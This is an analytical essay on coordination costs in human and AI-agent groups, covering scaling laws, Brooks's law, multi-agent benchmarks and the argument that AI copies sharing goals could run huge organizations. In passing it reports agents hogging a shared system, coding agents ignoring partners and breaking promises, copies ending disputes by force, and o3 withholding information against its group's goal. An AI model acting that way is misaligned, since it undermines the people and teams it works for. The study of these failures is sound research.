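| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 50 | 14.5 | 13.5 |
| 97 | 16.7 | 14.4 |
| 200 | 18.3 | 13.4 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 6.6 |

The job takes the least time when one more worker saves as much divisible work as it adds in keeping up, which happens at

*N* = √((1 − *a*)/*b*),

or about 97 workers. Beyond that point, adding workers lowers output, and 1,000 produce slightly less than ten. A parallelization exponent, which estimates a group's effective labour by raising the number of workers to a fixed power, can't represent this decline, because the estimate keeps rising.

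*Getting in the Zone for Successful Scalability* (2008) gives examples of tasks with and without contention and coherency costs. Searching separate texts in parallel involves neither. Contention arises when tasks lock a shared resource or have to run in order. Coherency cost arises when several machines have to keep their copies of the same data consistent.

Contention can also get much worse when workers compete for a place in the queue. In an experiment by Anthropic, agents sharing a system with limited capacity checked it up to 30 times per second to get their jobs through. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Each agent was trying to get its own jobs done, so some of this waste may count as incentive conflict.

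The performance of a large group is hard to predict from a small trial. In the example, coherency cost lowers output by only 0.6% with ten workers, which a trial could easily miss, but by two-thirds with 1,000. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes using a small pilot to estimate how many agents in a larger group would contribute independent evidence. This could save a lot of testing, but only if no new cost appears at the larger size.

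The decline also depends on every worker having to keep up with all the others. If each worker had to follow only ten colleagues, 1,000 workers would finish the job in 5.2 hours and produce 19.2 times as much as one worker. Dividing the work so that most workers can ignore most changes may therefore help more than making each update quicker to read.

### Larger groups and larger jobs

John Gustafson replied to Amdahl that people with more processors usually take on larger problems. Suppose 1,000 workers spend the same five hours on serial steps, but each then does 95 hours of separate work. In 100 hours, they finish a job that would take one worker 95,005 hours, so they are 950 times as fast. As *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions* (2008) puts Gustafson's law, the speedup is

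σ + (1 − σ)*N*,

where σ is the share of the group's own time that it spends on serial steps, or 0.05 in this example.

Amdahl's law gives the same answer for the larger job, because five serial hours are only 0.005% of 95,005. The laws differ in what they hold fixed. Gustafson's is more useful when there is plenty of similar work worth doing, such as testing 1,000 possible drugs instead of one, and less useful when a group needs one particular result by Friday. It also assumes the serial steps don't take longer as the job grows, although a larger program usually takes longer to design.

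A larger job may also give workers more to keep up with. If each worker in the example needs 36 seconds to take in each hour of each colleague's work, the 1,000 workers need 1,049 hours to finish and are only 91 times as fast as one worker. No matter how many more join, the group can't be more than 100 times as fast as one worker.

### Adding people to a late project

Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. His reasons were that some tasks can't be divided, newcomers take time from the people who train them, and a larger team has more pairs of people who may need to talk.

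The cost of training can be enough to delay a project. Suppose the present staff would finish in *D* months. A newcomer contributes nothing for the first *L* months and meanwhile takes up a share *t* of an experienced colleague's time. By the original finishing date, the newcomer has added *D* − *L* months of work and cost *tL* months of a colleague's. Hiring therefore brings the finish forward only if

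*D* > *L*(1 + *t*).

Five programmers with ten person-months of work left would finish in two months. If five newcomers join, each produces nothing while learning and takes up half of a colleague's time. The project then finishes after 1.75 months if learning takes one month. If learning takes two, it finishes after 2.5 months, half a month later than without them. This example leaves out the extra communication, which makes hiring less worthwhile.

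The evidence for Brooks's law is weaker than its fame suggests. Brooks drew mainly on his own experience and called his statement of the law an outrageous oversimplification. Tarek Abdel-Hamid and Stuart Madnick later simulated software projects and found that adding people to a late project always made it more expensive but did not always delay it further. A simulation can show when the mechanism would cause a delay, but not how often it does in real projects. Comparing real projects is difficult because managers are probably more likely to add people to those in the worst trouble.

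Newcomers need training even if they care only about the project, so the delay this causes is a residual coordination cost. Language model agents may need much less training, because they can already program and can read a project's notes quickly. The notes have to be good enough that newcomers don't need to interrupt anyone, and the tasks still have to be divisible.

### Small groups on different kinds of task

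In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (December 2025) reported how the kind of task affects groups of language model agents. They tested nine models, ranging from GPT-5 nano to GPT-5, Gemini 2.0 Flash to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Single agents and groups had the same limit on total reasoning steps. In some groups, agents worked independently and the system joined their results without checking them. In others, a coordinator assigned and reviewed the work.

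| Task | Success of single agent | Change with independent agents | Change with a coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | 0% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Software repairs | 52.2% | −15% | −3% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −50% |

The changes are relative to the single agent's success rate. Groups whose members discussed the task as equals did 9% better than single agents on web research and 6% better on office tasks. Across all tasks and types of group, the average change was −0.3%. The results for command-line tasks and software repairs are the least certain, because each model and type of group attempted only 20 tasks of each kind.

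The financial tasks were easy to divide among agents. One could read news about regulation while another read company filings and a third looked at operations. In Minecraft, a single agent could make a wall in three steps: look up the recipe, move the stone and craft the wall. A group assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see. The extra agents used up the budget on messages about work that didn't need to be divided.

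Kim and colleagues conclude that groups stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. This rule correctly predicted the outcome for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark on the command-line tasks and software repairs. However, they overstate its statistical support. Their strictest test supported the finding that agent systems did better on tasks where single agents also did better, but not the interaction between single-agent success and the number of agents, which bears directly on the rule. The rule also fails for office tasks, where discussion helped slightly although single agents already succeeded 63% of the time.

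The paper's account of token use also has a problem. It reports that all systems used the same number of reasoning tokens, but that groups combining a coordinator with discussion had only a fifth as many successes per 1,000 tokens as single agents, despite a similar success rate. These statements can't both be right if they count the same tokens. If the groups did use more tokens, they would look worse in a comparison that held token use equal.

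Most of the experiments used at most four agents. In preliminary tests with up to nine, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while groups of Gemini 2.5 Pro agents that discussed the task as equals did best with fewer. Two models are too few to establish a best group size, but the results fit the idea that stronger agents need less help.

### Splitting data among up to 100 agents

In *SILO-BENCH*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave each agent part of a dataset and asked the group to compute an answer from all of it. The dataset grew with the group, as in Gustafson's reply, so each agent always started with the same amount of data. For comparison, a single agent received the whole dataset. The table shows how much of the single agent's success rate the groups lost when every agent ran GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

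| Agents | Combining results, such as finding a maximum | Passing results to neighbours, such as running totals | Exchanging data with everyone, such as sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15% | 31% | 49% |
| 10 | 33% | 70% | 85% |
| 50 | 46% | 80% | 100% |
| 100 | 50% | 62% | 100% |

Groups lost more when their members depended more on one another, but a loss of 100% can reflect a small absolute difference. On tasks that involved exchanging data with everyone, the single agent succeeded 80% of the time with enough data for two agents but only 27% of the time with enough for 50. Groups of 50 never succeeded, so they lost 100% relative to the single agent, a difference of 27 percentage points. The test also required every agent to produce the complete answer, though in practice one agent reporting it might be enough.

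DeepSeek-V3.1 did better than GPT-OSS-120B, but the pattern was similar. On tasks that only required combining results, its success rate fell from 85% with two agents to 41% with 100. On the most interdependent tasks, it fell from 36% to zero.

Agents often chose a sensible way to communicate. When looking for a maximum, for example, most sent their results to one agent. Liu and colleagues examined about 300 runs to see what went wrong. In 37% of them, agents submitted an answer before they had enough information, and one agent did so after hearing from only 28 of 100 agents. In 30%, the agents gave different final answers, and in 29% they collected all the data but miscalculated. Some runs had more than one of these problems. On the most interdependent tasks, groups did worse when a leader emerged, because the leader had too much data to process.

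### Two programmers and one program

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, January 2026) tested pairs of coding agents on 652 tasks. Each agent had to add a different feature to the same program. The features were compatible but usually required changes to overlapping code. The agents could message each other at any time but couldn't see each other's work. When both had finished, the system merged their changes and tested both features.

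When two agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked together to add two features, they succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent that added both. Each agent could take up to 100 actions, so the pairs did worse despite being allowed twice as many actions in total.

Sending messages reduced conflicting edits but didn't significantly improve success. Agents were good at agreeing on who would edit which lines, especially if one proposed a plan in its first message. They were worse at agreeing on what the code should do. In one case, two agents divided the lines correctly but never discussed which values their code should use. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) quotes another exchange, in which one agent warned that a planned edit would cause a conflict and the other replied that it would add the whole section anyway.

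Khatua and colleagues reviewed 50 failures by hand. They attributed 42% to agents that ignored what their partner had clearly said it was doing, 32% to broken or uncheckable promises, and 26% to poor communication. Agents might have avoided some of these failures if they could have seen each other's code and checked their partner's claims. Khatua and colleagues say that human teams usually get more done when they add members, but their experiments don't include human pairs, and Brooks's law gives a reason to doubt that this is always true of software teams.

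In a smaller test on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Part of this drop may have come from having more to get right. If each new agent added a feature, and every feature had the same independent chance of working, success would fall to 57% with three agents and 47% with four. The actual drop was larger, which suggests that coordination also got harder.

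### Tokens per agent

In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (November 2026), Wu, Liang and Hu looked for the best number of agents for building web applications. They assigned eight applications to groups of one to 32 agents running Moonshot's Kimi K2 model. As the groups grew, the number of tokens used per agent fell, reached a minimum at about eight agents for most applications, and then rose.

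This doesn't mean that eight agents were the most productive. If one agent uses 100,000 tokens and eight use 40,000 each, use per agent falls by 60%, but the total more than triples, and the application may be no better and finished no sooner. This part of the study did not compare the quality of the applications or how long the groups took. The rise in larger groups fits a growing coherency cost, but it does not test Brooks's law, because nobody joined a project that was already late.

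Wu and colleagues also tested an arrangement that Brooks recommended, in which specialists support a central coordinator as a surgical team supports a surgeon. On five applications, this group completed 85.7% of the required functions, compared with 82.0% for Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic. The two used about the same number of tokens, but the group took 34% longer on average, mostly because of one application. With so few applications, the difference in completed functions is too small to show that the group was better.

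### Forty-five agents looking for flaws

In August 2026, Anthropic reported better results for a task that agents could do mostly on their own. It gave 45 agents the same instructions to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine and could share findings on a forum and review other agents' work. Another agent decided which flaws were real and new. For comparison, Anthropic had independent agents search assigned parts of the same projects.

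The coordinated agents, running Claude Mythos Preview, found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or 9.9 flaws per million tokens. The independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million, or 3.2 per million. However, the groups did not search the same code. About half of the flaws the coordinated agents found were outside the core directories, the only places the independent agents were supposed to look. Counting only flaws in those directories, Anthropic judged the two methods comparable in tokens per flaw.

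This comparison may be slightly unfair to the coordinated group, because it counts tokens they spent searching elsewhere. They found about 4.9 core flaws per million tokens even on that basis, although "about half" is too rough for a firm conclusion. The two methods found only 12 flaws in common, so using both would find more than either alone. The coordinated agents also built tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. Anthropic predicts that such coordination will eventually beat independent searching, but these results don't yet show that it does.

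### Eighty agents building one game

Anthropic also asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. Here, one agent's changes could break another's work. Agents submitted changes as pull requests, which are proposals to merge new code into the shared version.

Groups running Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Opus 4.6 merged a much smaller share of their pull requests as they grew. With 80 agents, the Sonnet 4.6 group opened 876 pull requests and the Opus 4.6 group opened 980, but both closed few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents abandoned them. Groups running Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, largely because the agents kept to their own files. Only groups running Claude Sonnet 5, the newest model tested, shared files extensively and still merged most of their work.

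Giving the agents set roles or putting one in charge made little difference. All the games were poor, with confusing interfaces and unplayable speeds. A high merge rate therefore shows that the agents' changes fitted together, not that the game was good. Anthropic did not report how well a single agent would have done with the same budget, so the experiment can't show whether any of the groups gained from having more members.

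In an early version of the experiment, 30 agents running the same model started at the same time, and 18 of them gave their code branch the same name. They had the same role and the same information, so nothing led them to choose different names. Numbering the agents or starting them one at a time would have avoided this particular clash.

### Why the results differ

Interdependence explains much of the difference between these experiments. One agent can miss a security flaw without affecting anyone else's search, but a change to a game's core code may force many agents to revise their work. In Gunther's law, *b* is close to zero for the search and much larger for the game. In the studies by Kim and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues, groups also did best on tasks with parts that agents could do separately.

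Dividing the files among agents reduces how much each has to keep up with, but the parts still have to work together. The agents in *CooperBench* could avoid editing the same lines and still produce incompatible features. If each agent keeps to its own files, someone has to settle how the files will fit together, before the work starts or after it ends. This may turn coherency overhead into a serial step.

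The results also depend on what the researchers held equal. Suppose one agent finishes a job in ten hours using ten million tokens, and five agents finish it in four hours using 15 million. The group is less efficient per token but 2.5 times as fast. Kim and colleagues limited the total number of reasoning steps, so their study could show which system did better within that limit, but not which would finish first if allowed more steps. Amdahl's law is about how much sooner a job finishes. A group that does worse with equal resources may still be worth using if time is short.

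### What newer models change

Kim et al., Liu et al., Khatua et al., and Wu et al. mostly tested models released in 2025, so their failure rates are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. Anthropic's results for Sonnet 5 show that a newer model can share files without leaving most of its work unmerged. But skill at finding security flaws does not ensure skill at working together. Mythos Preview found over six times as many flaws as Opus 4.8 in the coordinated search, yet it still largely avoided shared files in the game.

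Better models can also make groups less useful, because one agent can do more of the work alone. When Kim and colleagues published their study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in July 2026, they renamed it *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*. That conclusion applies most clearly when a task fits easily within one agent's time and context window. A more capable agent still can't search 15 projects as quickly as 45 agents that each work at the same speed.

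None of these experiments measured both *a* and *b* for a large project, so we can't tell from them where output would peak. In the 100-hour job, cutting the serial share would raise maximum output more than cutting the time spent keeping up with each colleague by the same proportion. If better agents cut the time spent keeping up with each colleague by 90%, the peak would move from 97 workers to 308, but maximum output would rise only from 14.4 to 17.8 times one worker's. If they instead cut the serial share from 5% to 0.5%, maximum output would rise to 40.2 times one worker's, with about 100 workers. For the fantasy game, the serial steps may include waiting for a person to judge whether it is fun, since Anthropic found that the models had poor taste in games and needed a lot of human direction.

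## The argument that shared goals remove coordination costs for AI copies

Several writers have argued that AI will make possible much larger organizations than people can run, because AI workers could all want the same thing. In its strongest form, the argument has four steps:

1. Most coordination costs in human organizations come from differences in what people want.
2. Copies of one AI model can all want the same thing.
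3. An organization of copies would therefore avoid most of those costs.
4. The costs that remain don't limit how large such an organization can usefully grow.

### The case for the argument

An early version of the argument concerns whole brain emulations, hypothetical programs that imitate particular human brains closely enough to do the same work. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) suggests saving an emulation in a state that its makers trust. To check its loyalty, they could test copies in staged situations and inspect the software. Copies might still change their values as their experiences diverged, so each would agree to be deleted after a short period of work and replaced by a fresh copy of the saved state. Shulman concludes that any number of copies could keep identical motives and cooperate without laws to enforce their agreements. A government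 could staff its army, bureaucracy and police with them.

Some of the gains Shulman predicts don't depend on coordination. If every short job starts from a copy saved when it was rested and alert, output might rise severalfold, but an employer running one job at a time would benefit just as much.

Nick Bostrom applies the idea to AI in a passage from *Superintelligence* (2014), quoted in a comment on Dai's *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019). He writes that the parts of an AI system need not have different preferences from the whole, so the system might avoid a good share of the inefficiency that conflicting interests cause in human enterprises. This claim is weaker than step 3 because Bostrom doesn't say how much of that inefficiency would remain.

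Wei Dai argues that large companies have cost advantages, but that their coordination costs grow faster than their workforce and eventually outweigh those advantages. Dai expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) to remove the main part of these costs, because copies of one AGI would have the same values and so could ask one another for information and trust the answers. Companies run by AGI could then keep merging and have their divisions charge one another efficient prices.

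To see what efficient prices are worth, suppose one monopolist makes a part at a cost of 2, and another builds it into a product at no further cost. At a price of *P*, customers buy 10 − *P* units. If the companies are separate, the first charges 6 for the part and the second charges 8 for the product, so they sell two units and earn 12 in total. If they merge and the first division supplies the part for 2, the best price for the product falls to 6, and they sell four units and earn 16. A human division manager might overstate the cost of the part to make the division look more profitable, but a loyal copy would report it accurately.

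Dwarkesh Patel says AI would also reduce coordination costs unrelated to motives. In his Dwarkesh Podcast essay *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), he imagines Google replacing its 30,000 middle managers with copies of one AI chief executive, which could exchange messages with each other with almost no loss of meaning. He says he is only 25% sure that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work.

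### How much of the cost comes from differing values

Dai supports the first step with lists of corporate failings and with *Moral Mazes*, a study of how managers behave in large companies. Neither shows what share of coordination costs comes from conflict, and Wentworth reached the opposite judgement from examples of information problems.

Patel also rejects the first step, although he accepts much of the conclusion. In *AGI is still 30 years away* (2025), he discusses the essay with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who helped him develop it. When Erdil says that AI might remove the conflict between workers and their firm, Patel replies that incentives are "a smaller piece of the puzzle" than bandwidth and information sharing. He thinks the most successful firms are those where the founder has kept a single vision alive for an unusually long time.

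Erdil agrees that this matters more, but suggests that a shared vision may be important partly because people's incentives would otherwise lead them to pursue different goals. A founder who keeps repeating the plan may be informing loyal staff, restraining disloyal ones, or both, so it is hard to tell from a firm's success which kind of cost its founder has reduced.

If Patel is right, giving workers the same goals would leave most coordination costs in place. His case for huge firms therefore depends on AI's ability to share and process information.

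### Whether copies keep the same values

The economist Robin Hanson answered Shulman in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on Overcoming Bias. He thinks Shulman pictures a mind's values as a small file that every part of a large system can store using almost no resources. Hanson doubts that values separate so cleanly from the rest of a mind. When the parts of a system adapt to different conditions, their values may change too, and finding and correcting the differences could take a lot of resources. He points out that successful species and organizations have achieved much more loyalty on small scales than on large ones.

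Replacing copies regularly would limit this drift, but Hanson argues that it would also greatly reduce innovation. Copies that have adapted to different tasks may have no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. If the organization keeps only the emulation that does best on average, that emulation may do much worse at each task than a specialist would.

Suppose a copy needs two hours to learn a customer's computer system. If a fresh copy replaces it every eight hours, each copy spends a quarter of its working time learning. Replacing copies every 40 hours cuts that to a twentieth, but gives each copy's values longer to drift. Shulman suggests taking a new snapshot once a copy has learned what it needs. This saves the learning time, but the snapshot also preserves any change in values that came with the learning, so someone has to test it again.

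Dai thinks AGI would have less trouble with this than emulations would. An employer who picks the best emulation for each task ends up with copies of many people with different values. Copies of one AGI could specialize and probably keep the same values. This is plausible for a language model that specializes by reading instructions and documents, because its weights don't change and the next session starts from the same point. Hanson's objection is stronger when developers train copies separately, since the training that teaches a skill can also change what a copy tries to do.

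Having the same values may not be enough either. A commenter on Hanson's post noted that emulations who all put the individual first would share a value but would not form a superorganism. Similarly, two copies that each want their own task to succeed share a value but have different goals.

In Anthropic's experiment, copies with incompatible instructions quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. Mythos 5 copies reached a truce in 98% of runs, but most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement.

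A designer can avoid such conflicts by giving every copy the same overall goal. But a large organization must also give its members different tasks, and a copy may pursue its task at the expense of the goal. OpenAI's o3 treated information as something to bargain with even though it was told to maximize the group's revenue. The second step is therefore achievable, but it takes more than copying the weights.

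### Loyal agents and a large plan

Hanson argues that even if copies do share values, they may not coordinate much better: "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination." He also thinks that property rights, contracts and trade can achieve most of the gains Shulman describes. Emulations could agree before their creation to start with certain resources and to shut down when they could no longer cover their own expenses. They would need property rights anyway as protection against copies of other emulations, and applying the same rules among themselves would add little burden. Hanson concludes that shared values would make organizations somewhat larger, but that there is no reason to expect one that spans civilization.

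The two monopolists in the example could also raise their joint earnings to 16 with a contract. The first company could sell the part for 2 and charge a fixed fee between 8 and 12, which would leave both at least as well off as before. But they may fail to agree on the fee if each has to guess the other's costs and has reason to distrust what the other says. Shared goals are most valuable in cases like this, where contracts work badly because people can gain by lying.

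Rohin Shah raised a different objection in 2019, while preparing a newsletter summary of Dai's post. He found the argument compelling, but noted that agents with the same goals could still have different information. Dai replied that in economics, "asymmetric information" refers to people who can't simply ask each other for the truth because their values differ. He thought moving information between copies would be a much smaller problem.

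Shah wasn't sure that shared goals would remove coordination costs. When he had worked in large companies, the difficulty was that the company's plan, so far as it had one, was too large and complex for him to understand easily, not that he wanted something different from the company. He suggested that working without everyone understanding the whole plan might be most efficient even with loyal agents, because explaining it to everyone could take a great deal of effort.

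Dai answered that loyal agents wouldn't all need to know the plan. The company could use an arrangement Hanson had described, in which each division works like a separate company and a chief executive looks for rare chances to gain by coordinating them. The divisions could still charge one another efficient prices, so merging would remain worthwhile.

Shah objected that the divisions would no longer compete with outside firms, so the company would lose one way to tell which ones were doing badly. He guessed this loss was small, and said he was now more convinced that conflicts between employers and their agents cost significantly more than other coordination problems. Dai pointed out that each division could keep separate accounts and the company could close one that lost money. Shah replied that a division might have become the only supplier of its product, leaving nothing to replace it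 with, but he wasn't sure this would happen.

Dai, too, remained somewhat uncertain because of Hanson's remark about value matching. He had looked for a list by Hanson of the other factors that affect coordination but had not found one, and Hanson had not answered when Dai asked. Economists and computer scientists had been describing such factors for decades, from Marschak's theory of teams to the consensus problem, but neither Dai nor Shah mentions this work in the exchange. Their agreement that conflict is the larger cost is therefore an informed guess.

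### Whether the remaining costs limit size

Dai's answer to Shah is a good argument that one owner could control a very large organization. Because the owner can leave the divisions alone, merging them should sacrifice little more than the chief executive's time and the comparison with outside firms. But if the chief executive rarely intervenes, the divisions don't work together any more closely than separate companies would. So Dai's argument doesn't show that a million copies could work effectively on one interdependent project.

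For a project like that, it matters which costs grow with the number of workers. Suppose each person in a firm of 1,000 works 40 hours a week and loses nine hours to conflicts of interest and one to keeping up with colleagues. The time each person spends keeping up grows in proportion to the workforce. The table shows the number of workers that maximizes total useful hours.

| Time each worker loses to conflict | Best size with conflict | Best size without conflict |
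|---|---|---|
| Stays at nine hours as the firm grows | 15,500 | 20,000 |
| Grows in proportion to the workforce | 2,000 | 20,000 |

In both cases, conflict causes 90% of the original firm's coordination costs. Removing it raises the best size by less than a third in the first case and tenfold in the second. So the first three steps can all be true even if the largest useful team hardly grows. Dai's view that coordination costs rise faster than the workforce fits the second case better, if conflict causes that rise.

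Even in the second case, output peaks at 20,000 workers, unless AI makes keeping up with colleagues much easier or each worker has to follow only a few of them.

Patel gives another reason why firms might stop growing. Drawing on an essay by the writer Gwern Branwen, he argues that a firm's internal plans need an outside test, which markets provide through profits and losses. A firm that grows too large may plan efficiently for conditions that no longer exist. Loyal managers would report their results accurately, but they might have no independent rival's results to compare them with. For this reason, Patel doesn't think a single firm would inevitably take over the economy.

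### Whether AI lowers the remaining costs too

Patel's imagined chief executive could run as many copies as the firm could afford. They would review every change to the firm's software, answer customers and negotiate with suppliers, all according to one vision. A larger central model would learn from everything they saw. The copies would communicate through their internal numerical representations instead of words, with "approximately no miscommunication, ever again". In a footnote, though, Patel suggests that keeping messages short may be useful because it makes the sender work out what matters.

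Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, use economic theory to reach a similar conclusion. They start from Friedrich Hayek's argument that central planners can't obtain the local, often unspoken knowledge that good decisions depend on. AI could weaken this argument by turning local knowledge into data that a head office can use, and by letting the head office process much more of it.

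In their model, *N* local managers each run one asset, and the head office can process information about only *K* of them. Coordinating the assets multiplies the value of further investment in each by λ. A manager working alone can achieve a share α of the value that the manager and head office could achieve together. If the managers are alike, central ownership is certain to do better when

λ > (*N*/*K*)(1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

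With 100 managers and α at 0.2, coordination must multiply value by 12 if the head office can handle ten assets, but by only 1.2 if it can handle all 100.

The managers in this model have their own interests. Owning an asset gives them something to fall back on if bargaining with the head office fails, so they invest more in it. Loyal copies wouldn't need this incentive, so the case for central control is stronger for them than for people. A head office would still be limited in what it can learn and what it can process.

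Earlier technology provides some support. In the 1980s, a central system at Mrs. Fields Cookies told its shops when to mix dough, when to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores by satellite and let managers at headquarters decide what each one stocked. Both businesses consist of many similar shops whose sales are easy to record. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that AI may handle rare situations badly and that delays can favour local decisions. They also note that codified knowledge can be sent out to local managers, which would help them do without the centre. On balance, they expect considerably more centralization.

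Anthropic's experience with current agents is evidence against this argument. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic wrote that for agents, "transmitting context is about as costly as acting on it". People may spend an hour in a meeting to avoid weeks of misdirected work, but an agent might finish a small task in the time it takes to explain it to another. According to Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, groups of agents typically use three to ten times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks. When Anthropic split software work among planner, programmer, tester and reviewer agents, the agents used more tokens on coordination than on the work itself. Anthropic recommends letting the agent that writes a feature also test it, because that agent already knows why it made each choice.

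These findings show that sharing goals and weights hasn't made communication easy so far. They don't refute Patel, who is describing future systems that exchange something richer than text. But even if a message were perfectly clear, the receiver would still have to work out what it implies for its own task.

Some of the disagreement comes from confusing copying an agent with combining what different agents have learned. An agent copied together with its context already knows everything the original knew. Combining what different agents have learned is much harder. Suppose 100 copies have each gathered 10,000 tokens of findings. The organization could easily duplicate one of them, but it would lose the other 99 sets of findings. For every copy to learn everything, each would have to read 990,000 tokens, which would nearly fill a context window of a million.

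Patel's central model might avoid this by training on the copies' experiences, much as Tesla improves its driving software with data from many cars. This would work well for lessons that stay useful for months, but less well for a deadline that changed this morning.

### The remaining costs, one by one

Copying affects each of the residual costs differently.

| Cost | Copying lowers | Copying leaves | Copying may raise |
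|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Differences in background knowledge | Differences in what copies have seen since training | The chance that all copies overlook the same thing |
| Attention | The shortage of capable managers | The limit on what one copy can read | The number of reports someone has to read |
| Routing | The need to ask about general knowledge | The search for whoever holds a particular fact | The difficulty of telling copies apart |
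| Computation | The cost of reusing a plan in similar situations | The difficulty of finding a good plan for new ones | The number of possible joint plans |
| Communication | Differences in vocabulary and conventions | Delays, lost messages and reading time | The total volume of messages |
| Aggregation | Disagreements that come from different starting beliefs | The work of combining separate evidence | Shared errors |
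| Serial steps | Time spent training newcomers | The order in which steps have to happen | The share of time spent waiting, as other work speeds up |

Copying helps most with general knowledge and skill. An organization with one excellent AI manager can make thousands of copies, which will all share the same technical vocabulary. This is a large advantage over human firms, which have to find and train such managers one at a time.

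Shared goals help less with the central model's limited attention than Patel suggests. If each of 30,000 managers sent the model a daily report of 1,000 tokens, the reports would total 30 million tokens a day, enough to fill 30 context windows of a million tokens each. The firm would again need intermediate managers to combine them. Even if all the managers shared one vision, two of them could approve incompatible changes because neither had seen what the other approved.

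Copying is most likely to hurt a group when its members need to do different things or notice one another's mistakes. Anthropic asked a group of agents to each create something impressive. More than half built either a compiler or a ray tracer, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures, although they could have warned one another. In a writing exercise with no set subject, several agents gave their first story the same title. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more because their contexts will differ, but still much less than people do in the same situation.

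An organization can reduce this problem by giving copies different roles and evidence, or by using several different models. Using different models loses some of the benefits of copying, because the models may not share the same values or vocabulary. Hanson's objection about specialists applies here too, since variety helps an organization find new ideas but also makes its members harder to keep aligned.

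Lower coordination costs may also lead organizations to attempt more complicated work. Besiroglu argues similarly that AI would improve a central planner's ability to collect and process information, but the economy would become more complex at the same time. Patel suggests that Apple, with its current computers, could probably have run the economy of ancient Uruk but couldn't run today's world economy.

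## Estimating what a large population of AI copies is worth

Forecasters estimating how much research a large population of AI copies could do often combine the group's losses into one number, the parallelization exponent λ. *N* workers have an effective labour of *N*^λ, where λ is usually less than 1. The table shows how much the estimate depends on λ.

| Exponent λ | Effective labour of a million copies | Gain from doubling the copies | Increase in copies needed to double effective labour |
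|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 250 | 32% | 5.7 times |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 41% | 4 times |
| 0.7 | 16,000 | 62% | 2.7 times |

### Where the exponent comes from

The exponent comes from the economics of growth. In a model that Charles Jones published in 1995, research effort *E* improves the level of technology *A* at a rate proportional to

*A*^(1 − β) · *E*^λ.

If β is positive, each further percentage improvement takes more effort than the last, because ideas get harder to find. If λ is less than 1, doubling the effort less than doubles the speed of progress, for instance because two teams sometimes make the same discovery at the same time.

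Tom Davidson applied this reasoning to AI research in his 2023 model of AI takeoff and in his 2025 work with Tom Houlden at the research organization Forethought. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which forecasts when AI will reach milestones such as fully automated coding, also counts each extra worker for less as the number of workers grows.

Nobody has observed a million AI researchers at work, so any exponent used at that scale is an extrapolation. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland use an exponent of 0.7 for a laboratory that grows from 800 to 4,000 people and 0.3 for one that grows from 4,000 to 200,000. They did not measure the lower value but chose it as a deliberately harsh allowance for the difficulty of using so many people. At 0.3, the fifty-fold increase in staff is worth a factor of 3.2, compared with 15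 at 0.7.

The exponent also mixes coordination costs with other losses. Suppose 100 researchers each pick one of 100 equally promising ideas at random. On average they try only 63 of them. A list of who was trying what would let them try the other 37, so that loss is a residual coordination cost. Now suppose they have the list, but the best idea is worth 1, the second best 1/√2, the third best 1/√3, and so on. Together they produce 18.6 times as much as one researcher working on the best idea, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.63. The exponent is below 1 because most of them are working on weaker ideas, not because they coordinate poorly.

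An exponent estimated from human research would partly reflect conflicting incentives, since rival laboratories hide results from one another. It could therefore be too low for copies that share a goal. It could also be too high, because copies tend to think of the same things. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones, though today's AI teams are much less varied.

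### A ceiling on useful workers

A constant exponent implies that enough workers could make progress arbitrarily fast, which Trammell finds implausible. He imagines engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. They have to identify, install and test improvements, probably several times over, and no number of extra engineers with today's tools could finish in ten minutes. But with an exponent of 0.5, the formula implies that a million times as many engineers would work a thousand times as fast.

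Trammell therefore adds to the model a limit on how many researchers can work usefully at once. The limit depends on what he calls parallelization technology, the tools and methods for dividing up research, coordinating it and combining the results. If current tools set the limit at 10,000, raising the number of researchers to a million adds nothing until the tools improve.

Once AI does all research, the pace of progress depends on how fast the ceiling rises. If it keeps up with the growing supply of AI researchers, progress accelerates as the standard models predict. If it rises more slowly than that supply but faster than technology in general, progress still accelerates, but by less. If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once but not keep raising it indefinitely.

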